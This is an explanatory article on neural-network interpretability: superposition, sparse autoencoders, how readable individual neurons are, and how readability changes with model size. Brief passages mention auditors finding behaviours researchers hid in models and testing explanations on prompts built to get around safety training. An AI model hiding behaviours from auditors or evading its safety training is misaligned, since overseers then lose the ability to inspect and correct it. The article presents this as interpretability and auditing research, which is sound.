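One can show this with coin tosses. Make each direction by tossing a coin d times and writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The dot product of two such directions is the number of tosses on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by d. This is usually close to 0, for the same reason that a long series of tosses is usually close to half heads. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the exceptions:

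P(|dot product| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/2)

N random directions make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). If N is at most e^(dε²/4), this expected number is less than 1, so some set of N directions has no such pair. With 1,000 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.2, that guarantees about 22,000 directions. With 10,000 dimensions and a stricter limit of 0.1, which keeps every pair at least 84 degrees apart, it guarantees about 72 billion.

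Small overlaps can still add up. If k features are active at once in d dimensions, each with strength 1, reading any one of them picks up an error of about √(k/d) from the rest. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, the error is around 0.1, which is easy to tell apart from a signal of 1. With 10,000 active features, it is as large as the signal. The scheme therefore needs features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Many probably are. A feature for Colorado, for example, would be absent from most sentences.

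In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then restore it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. In one experiment, the network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When every feature was always active, it kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by using overlapping directions, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however sparse the features were.

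Five features in two dimensions are enough to see why the ReLU matters. Point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours then have a dot product of 0.309, and the other pairs −0.809. Let the output for each feature be ReLU(1.447 × dot product − 0.447), which is the network above with suitable weights:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
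|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the bias and the ReLU remove all the interference. With two neighbouring features active, the output contains the right features, but their values are too large. In the last row, directions 1 and 3 add up to a short arrow pointing exactly along direction 2, so the output contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, and neither of the features that are present.

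If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, 81 percent of inputs have two or more active features, and the scheme is useless. If each is active 1 percent of the time, only about one input in 1,000 has two or more. Storing five features instead of two may then be worth an occasional serious error.

This explains how a network could benefit from superposition, but it doesn't show whether real networks use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

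### Unpacking the features

If a network does store its features this way, a researcher who knew the directions could read them off. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes the first network's activations a, turns them into a much longer list f, and uses f to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)
â = W₂f + b₂
loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second part penalises active entries, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one feature, such as "this text is in French", but the loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the entries. The researcher also has to choose the length of the list and the penalty λ.

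The copy is also imperfect. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated that replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones at a single layer of a language model typically makes it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make things worse. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the change in loss on an ordinary scale, where the two rises look the same. Neel Nanda, who led the work on clock addition, broadly agreed but pointed out that it is hard to convert loss into computing power accurately.

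A neat feature might not even be evidence that the network learned anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title of their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistical methods of the time showed activity in its brain related to the people's emotions.

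A feature also may not always be a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding the same vector at four different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks. An autoencoder of the kind above would treat those as four amounts of one feature. Hewitt accepts that reading and steering along directions often works, but argues that researchers should test this in each case rather than assume it.

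### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers put up with these problems partly because neurons looked so much worse. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. In an automated study at OpenAI the same year, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. By the study's most generous measure, only 5,203 of those neurons, about 1.7 percent, had a description that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activation.

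Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that such results reflected the tools and the early networks more than neurons in general. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he re-examines the evidence that had convinced him of superposition. He and Olah had interpreted the car circuit as storing a car feature among dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but he found no later neuron that reads the combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

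He blames InceptionV1's confusing last layers on its architecture, and says weak tools made them look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements that others had devised to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and the result held across a 300-fold range of network sizes. If he is right, the early evidence for tangled neurons came partly from a design flaw that engineers later fixed for unrelated reasons.

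He thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect others that develop from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but someone who watched it during training can see how one led to the other.

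In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a neuron can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

These figures are preliminary and depend heavily on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one job if we count only the strong activations, but perhaps three, or one vague one, if we count them all. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against taking the 90 percent too seriously. He cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many there are.

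That distinction matters for science because researchers can study an orderly process of growth, but it is less helpful to someone trying to interpret a single weight. If a neuron responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", its connections probably mean the same thing in both cases, but they may not if it responds to both a ship and the steam engine.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and has a commercial interest in networks being readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during those talks. This is a reason to want outside tests, which are possible because anyone can download the Qwen models.

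### Three tests on one model

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed measurements of the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This model is a mixture of experts, which means it has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations out of 4,096 in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so a person explaining how the model handles one token can mostly ignore the weak neurons. The model may still need those neurons for other tokens, because different neurons are strong on different tokens.

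This is evidence against one version of superposition. If the model stored important features as weak patterns across thousands of neurons, deleting the weak activations should have raised its loss a lot. But weak activations are also where we would expect to see interference, because when many features share the same neurons, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. A study that focuses on strong activations will therefore tend to find neurons that look untangled. A small average rise in loss could also hide a large effect on something the model rarely does.

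The percentage also leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule once the shared expert's neurons are counted, compared with 7.8 percent in the router-chosen experts alone. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss, which is still a small share. However, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token even though the share falls, and that in two other mixtures of experts much of the apparent tidiness came from how the router sorted tokens.

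In their second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped its activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The team says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but the number of modes is small.

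Grouping activations by their role in the computation is sensible, since texts that look unrelated may activate a neuron for the same reason. But this defines a mode by what the network does with a neuron's response, whereas the raters in 2023 had to say what the neuron responds to. Some of the improvement since 2023 comes from this change of definition rather than from better models.

Finally, the team had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. "US states" would be a poor description of the Colorado neuron, but it would still separate passages about Colorado from most random passages. A harder test would be to tell passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

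Simulation is a harder test, in which the second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and these predictions replace the real activations. Removing a neuron makes the original network's predictions worse, and the simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and the best possible simulation could repair 80, a score of 73 percent would mean repairing about 58. The test covers only the stretches of text where the neuron is highly active.

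The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because an agent that had only found a coincidence in the collection probably couldn't beat every example in it.

How far these results extend depends on the kind of text tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for the same tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get around its safety training. Ordinary text is a reasonable place to start, but people worry most about models doing something unexpected in unfamiliar situations, where good descriptions of familiar behaviour may not help.

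### What a neuron adds

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons output rather than what triggers them. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers to this stream, multiplied by its activation. So even a neuron with many triggers has only one output pattern, which it can add or subtract.

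*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars. An earlier automated description of when it activates did not mention the name.

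To read such outputs, they use the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the technique nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages that change over many texts. The average is the nudge's typical effect, which one can translate into the words it makes more likely.

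Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it measures what a neuron adds, not what it responds to. Cammarata's 90 percent is about what neurons respond to, so subtracting the 1 percent from 100 doesn't check it.

Another limitation of the lens is that it picks up only concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues think these sit on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". If a neuron adds one named concept and also contributes to something without a name, the lens may show only the first.

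Removing a single neuron rarely erases a fact from a model; that usually takes changes to many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can involve many neurons and still be readable. Researchers had often taken the number of neurons involved as a sign that facts were too scattered to read. The finding also suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons, by using a different combination of neurons for each fact. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons out of a thousand.

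In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using individual neurons for safety work. They report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. These results show that neurons are useful without an autoencoder, though they don't prove that the descriptions are complete.

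### Crowded streams and tidy neurons

Superposition might still exist somewhere else in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models compress features in the residual stream and not in their neurons. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each transformer layer that contains the neurons.)

She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The drawbacks of correcting the resulting errors inside the neurons would probably outweigh the benefits. And when researchers used a new method to split a model's weights into working parts, they found fewer parts in use than there were neurons.

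Llama-3.1-8B illustrates the second reason. It has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions per token. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output patterns cannot all be perpendicular, however tidy the neurons are.

The pentagon works in much the same way. Its five features share the two numbers of h, but each of the five ReLU units that read those numbers represents only one feature. The ReLU is needed there to cut off small overlaps before they spread. So the mathematics of superposition may be right even if researchers were wrong to apply it to neurons. Linsefors limits her claim to well-trained models that are short of capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

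Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe the neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. But the problem they study would remain even if Cammarata and Linsefors were right that the neurons are tidy. Two parts that communicate through a crowded stream can appear to be strongly connected just because the direction one writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from. A neuron for the Titanic might seem to excite one for tax law, although no text ever makes them interact. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In an earlier analysis of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

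A person who knows what every neuron does may therefore still misread the connections between them. Checking which neurons are active together removes many of the false connections. But the explanation then depends on the texts used for checking, and an unusual prompt might activate two neurons that were never active together in those texts.

### What would readable neurons tell us?

Neurons in current language models are probably much easier to interpret than the 2023 scores suggested. Goodfire has a commercial interest in its evidence, but Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view by a different method. inneratom-ai also credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and accurate. The 90 percent figure is much less certain, and inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test it.

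Even if that figure is right, it leaves a lot unexplained. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, each with two poles, which makes about 3.3 million poles. If nobody understands 2 to 4 percent of them, that is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. The percentage alone doesn't show whether these are unimportant or are involved in unusual behaviour that short descriptions handle badly. Neurons are also only part of the model, because a transformer has attention heads too, which move information from one token to another.

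How well the descriptions work together also matters. In the clock-addition network, Nanda's formulas could replace most of the neurons at once. The 73 percent for Qwen measures how well a description can replace a single neuron. If thousands of descriptions replaced their neurons together, small errors could cancel out or build up from layer to layer, and we can't tell which from the single-neuron score.

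Understanding each part of a system is not always enough to understand the whole. The transistors in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied are simple switches, but the chip was still hard to explain. "Colorado" is a much more informative label for a language-model neuron than "switch" is for a transistor, but a list of such labels still doesn't explain why a model gave one answer and not another.

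In terms of Clune's comparison between a network and an economy, researchers are now getting to know the people, if Cammarata is right.

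## Do networks become harder to read as they grow?

Clune forecast that networks would become more opaque as they grew. But they could also become easier to read, because a larger network has more neurons and so could have a separate neuron for each feature instead of several features sharing one.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected networks to become harder to read, then easier, then harder again, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote the post under the name evhub after a long exchange with Olah, but stressed that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

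On this view, the simplest models are easy to read. Linear regression, for example, predicts a quantity from a single weighted sum, and each weight shows how much one input matters. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper, until the models reach roughly human level. After that, Olah guessed, models would move to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people. Hubinger suspected that models would become harder to read at this stage only if people worked unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

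Olah's curve follows how capable a model is, not how large it is. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to read than AlexNet. InceptionV1 was more advanced, but it was also about nine times smaller, with about 6.8 million parameters compared with AlexNet's roughly 60 million. Clune and Olah could therefore both be right if better design makes networks more capable while size makes them harder to read.

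### Tests on image networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the optimistic prediction with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They picked units at random from each of nine image networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to one with 89 million parameters. A unit here is usually a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

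For each unit, an online worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The worker then saw two new images and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Someone who knew the answer in 60 percent of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score. Most differences between the networks were too small to be statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either.

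The largest network had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the nine networks differed in design as well as size. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a decade of progress in image recognition than about size alone. The test was also lenient. A neuron like the one for cats and cars could pass it, because the reference images would show both.

Workers also had an easy choice, since the two new images were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images for two of the networks, scores dropped sharply, even at the mildest of three harder settings. So people could recognise what activated a unit most but had a poor idea of its ordinary behaviour. Making the test slightly harder changed scores more than switching to another network did.

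Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with an automatic score that agrees well with human results. The work, also presented as *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, covers more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units, and the same pattern appeared within a network as it trained. Olah's curve predicts the opposite for networks still well below human level.

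However, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports lower scores for smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and InceptionV1. Vision transformers, a newer family, also usually scored lower. These scores estimate how clear and how mixed a unit's example images look to people, while the 2024 score estimates how well people can predict what activates the unit. These two reasonable measures give conflicting results, and the networks differ in many ways besides size, so it is hard to attribute either result to size.

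Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 avoids part of this problem, because the versions that stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes all had the same improved design. The smaller versions had coarser concepts. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific kinds.

This doesn't fit the early dip in Olah's curve, where weaker models are supposed to have confused concepts. A neuron for cars in general is less informative, but it isn't confused. Someone who sees it activate knows that the network has detected a car, but not whether it has distinguished a taxi from a police car. Cammarata's comparison is the most direct here, but it rests largely on his own judgement of what counts as readable. He reports similar results in language models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

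### Neurons that several models share

Another way to look for readable neurons is to check which ones appear in more than one model. If two separately trained models both have a neuron that activates on the same words, that neuron probably represents something real in the text and not an accident of training.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of similarly sized language models, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, and counted two neurons as shared, or "Rosetta neurons", if each was the other's closest match.

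Larger models had more shared neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total. It was proportional to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The clearest data come from smaller models in the Pythia family, where each comparison is between two training runs of the same model:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Shared neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
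| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

From the first row to the last, the number of neurons grows 32-fold and the number of shared neurons tenfold. Untrained networks produced few matches, and larger ones produced no more than expected by chance, so the matching method alone doesn't explain the trend.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how much a neuron's output favours a few tokens rather than being spread over the whole vocabulary. The average score rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For image networks, they used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that activated a neuron most all showed one visual feature. As these networks grew, GPT-5.4 found such a feature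 more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest.

A shared neuron can be very precise. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the team used the activation of one shared neuron that responded to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means finding all of the JavaScript and nothing else. An unshared neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations also appeared to be on JavaScript, scored 0.09, and choosing at random scored 0.06.

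These results could explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. They drew units at random, and most neurons are not shared. In the Pythia models, unshared neurons rise from 83 to 95 percent of the total as the models grow. Researchers looking for clean neurons will find more of them in a larger model, but a random sample may show that the average neuron is slightly less clean.

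Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of how a network divides up its capacity. Rank the features by importance, and suppose that feature number r has importance r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Let s_r be how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature, as the ratio of the feature's signal to everything else the neuron picks up. A network with N neurons then maximises

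Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), with the total of all s_r at most κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a muddled feature helps more than polishing a clean one. In the best solution, a little extra cleanness must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) has to be equal for all of them. This gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest.

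The total cleanness in this formula is roughly r₀^β/(β − 1). Since this total can't exceed κN, the cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If β is 1.5, a network with eight times as many neurons has four times as many clean features. The most important features also get cleaner, because r₀/r rises for each of them.

The formula matches the observed growth, but it assumes that the network has more features than neurons and mixes the less important features together, which is the form of superposition that Cammarata and Linsefors doubt. A neuron might also be easy to read but have no match in another model. For example, one model could have a neuron for taxis where another has one for cars and one for yellow things. The test on language models has a similar weakness, since a neuron with a clear job that doesn't favour particular words will score near zero. Dravid and colleagues describe their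 measures as proxies, and the evidence that shared neurons are readable is stronger than the evidence that the others are not.

### How many neurons does one token need?

Readable neurons are less useful if explaining a single prediction takes hundreds of thousands of them. The Goodfire team had tested how many neurons one model needs per token. In November 2026, inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

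inneratom-ai allowed every model the same 2.9 percent rise in loss that the Goodfire team had reported, then measured how many of its most active neurons the model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of their neurons. These came from four families:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
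|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | about 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | about 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | about 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | about 1.2× |

The last column gives the average rise per doubling in model size between a family's smallest and largest models. This rough calculation uses only the two endpoints, but it makes the families easier to compare, since Gemma 3 covers a 100-fold range of sizes and Granite only a fourfold one.

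In all four families, larger models kept more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The smallest has about 37,000 neurons in total (14,000 divided by 0.379), and the largest has about 1.33 million, or 36 times as many. The number kept therefore rose roughly 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9), as the table shows.

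The number that matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Because the share falls, a person can ignore almost four fifths of the largest model's neurons on any one token. But at one second per remaining neuron, studying a single token would take about four hours in the smallest model and more than three days in the largest.

Nobody would explain a prediction that way, and the counts probably exaggerate the work involved, because the test selects strongly active neurons whether or not they affect the prediction. If the question is why the model named a particular city, some of the selected neurons will respond only to the sentence's grammar or language. Choosing neurons by their effect on one answer should leave far fewer.

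The test may also be stricter for larger models. They start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent increase is a smaller amount. For example, a small model with a loss of 3.0 is allowed an increase of 0.087, while a large one with a loss of 2.0 is allowed only 0.058. As Bushnaq pointed out about sparse autoencoders, the last improvements in loss also take the most computing power. Some of the extra neurons may therefore be needed to preserve the abilities that make the larger model better. This seems unlikely to account for a 20-fold rise, but no one has separated the effect of the stricter test from that of model size.

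Factors other than size also matter. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs 121,000 neurons per token, more than the 105,000 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of two Granite mixture-of-experts models, the larger needs more neurons per token, which inneratom-ai attributes mostly to its having more layers.

inneratom-ai is little known, and this was the group's first post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. The study came out on November 28, 2026, so other researchers have had almost no time to check it. The models are public and the method is simple, which should make errors easy to find. For now, the fact that the number rises in all four families is more trustworthy than any single figure in the table.

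### Circuits for the same task

Researchers can also choose a single task and measure how much of each model the task requires. This avoids counting neurons that are active for other reasons.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to continue with D. An algorithm removed connections between each model's parts as long as the model could still do the task, and the team treated the remaining connections as the circuit.

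The size of such a circuit is hard to measure. The team repeated the search on common and rare tokens and found 75 circuits in all. Circuits within the same model differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits did at least 99 percent as well as the full circuits. The size of a circuit depends partly on which connections the algorithm happens to choose from those that would work equally well, so two models that need the same number of connections for the task could still end up with circuits of different sizes.

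*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts attention heads instead and finds no steady growth. It studies induction, a similar kind of copying in which a model that has read "Harry Potter" earlier in a text predicts "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry".

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 3–6 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
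| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 4 | 256 |

The models cover only an eightfold range of active parameters, and the larger of the two Pythia models has fewer heads. Counting heads also makes circuits look simpler than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of its chosen parts, not just the connections in the circuit. A circuit of three heads may therefore depend on many connections that the count leaves out.

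Still, it makes sense that a simple task like copying a name doesn't need more heads in a larger model. The extra capacity presumably goes into harder tasks, and if the small model can't do those at all, the circuits for them can't be compared across sizes.

### Models designed to be readable

All the models above were built to perform well, and researchers tried to understand them afterwards. In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs reported how size affects language models that have to learn human concepts during training.

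Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, added a concept module between the main network and the output. It contains more than 33,000 concepts that people can name, which the model learns from labelled text, and about three times as many unnamed ones that it works out for itself. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

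The team trained models with a thousandfold range of computing power and tracked four measures. All four improved as computing power increased, both in models that write one token after another and in diffusion models, which fill in blanks. The team then used the trends in the small diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Actual |
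|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the score that comes from concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The predictions are fairly good, although the trends explain only 49 to 75 percent of the variation between the small models. Treating model size and amount of training text separately raises this to between 62 and 94 percent. It also changes the prediction for overlap to 0.62, which puts the actual figure between the two predictions.

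Madsen and colleagues conclude that, by these measures, their models become easier to understand with scale. This is the best evidence for steady improvement, though it covers only the last step of the computation. A reader can see that the concept "chemistry" raised a word's score, but explaining why the main network identified the passage as being about chemistry is as hard as in any other transformer, and that network contains most of the parameters.

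The 0.876 also includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean that 88 percent of each prediction comes from named concepts. One of the four measures, the error in detecting named concepts, is a test of ability, because we would expect a stronger model to be better at recognising chemistry whether or not anyone could understand how it did so.

The smallest models in the comparison are also unusual. The list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the module makes up about 89 percent of a model whose main network has 10 million parameters, but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. Part of the improvement at larger sizes may come from this drop in the module's share.

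The module doesn't seem to reduce performance more as models grow. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. If developers can add readable parts to large models without losing much performance, then how much harder networks become to read as they grow depends partly on how developers choose to build them.

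### Is the data more important than the size?

Larger models usually train on more data, so the data could cause some of these trends. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons supports this possibility, because a network that has to store more facts about the world will be harder to summarise, however many neurons it has.

The amount of training text doesn't explain the trend in shared neurons. Dravid and colleagues compared the Pythia models after equal amounts of training. From about 50 billion tokens onwards, the number of shared neurons varied with model size in the same way at every stage. Training a given model on more text after that point barely changed its number of shared neurons. The 410-million-parameter model had 5,154 after 52 billion tokens and 5,178 after 300 billion.

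Larger Guide Labs models were better at detecting named concepts and keeping them separate from unnamed ones, but how well a concept's name matched its words depended mostly on the amount of training text. With a fixed budget, a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less text.

Neither comparison varied the kind of text the models were trained on. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources. Testing Lillicrap and Kording's idea would require training models of the same size on text of different complexity, such as children's stories and the whole internet, and comparing how easy the models are to read.

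testingthewaters raises a different objection, which concerns the texts that researchers use to test their explanations. Prompts can contain strings that make a model behave strangely, or the special instructions that developers emphasise in training, and a good account of ordinary text may not cover these. testingthewaters suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we would learn by just reading the prompt.

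Some evidence suggests that the choice of test matters a lot. Zimmermann and colleagues got much lower scores from less extreme images, and Bayat Makou and colleagues got larger circuits from rare tokens although the computation seemed to be the same. Testing small and large models on the same everyday text gives a fair comparison for that text, but a larger model can usually do more things that never come up in such text, such as learning an invented code from a few examples in a prompt. Everyday text would then cover a smaller part of what the larger model can do, and explanations of that model would look more complete than they are.

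### What changes with size

Single neurons don't seem to get steadily harder to read as networks grow. Cammarata's networks stayed readable over a 300-fold range, people did about equally well on nine image networks, and larger language models have more neurons with precise, recognisable functions. The clearest contrary evidence comes from the 835 image networks, where better classifiers had less readable units, but those networks also differed in design. There is also little evidence that neurons get steadily easier to read, except in models that developers train to be readable. Cammarata's results cast doubt on the early dip in Olah's curve, and none of these studies tests whether very capable models use alien concepts.

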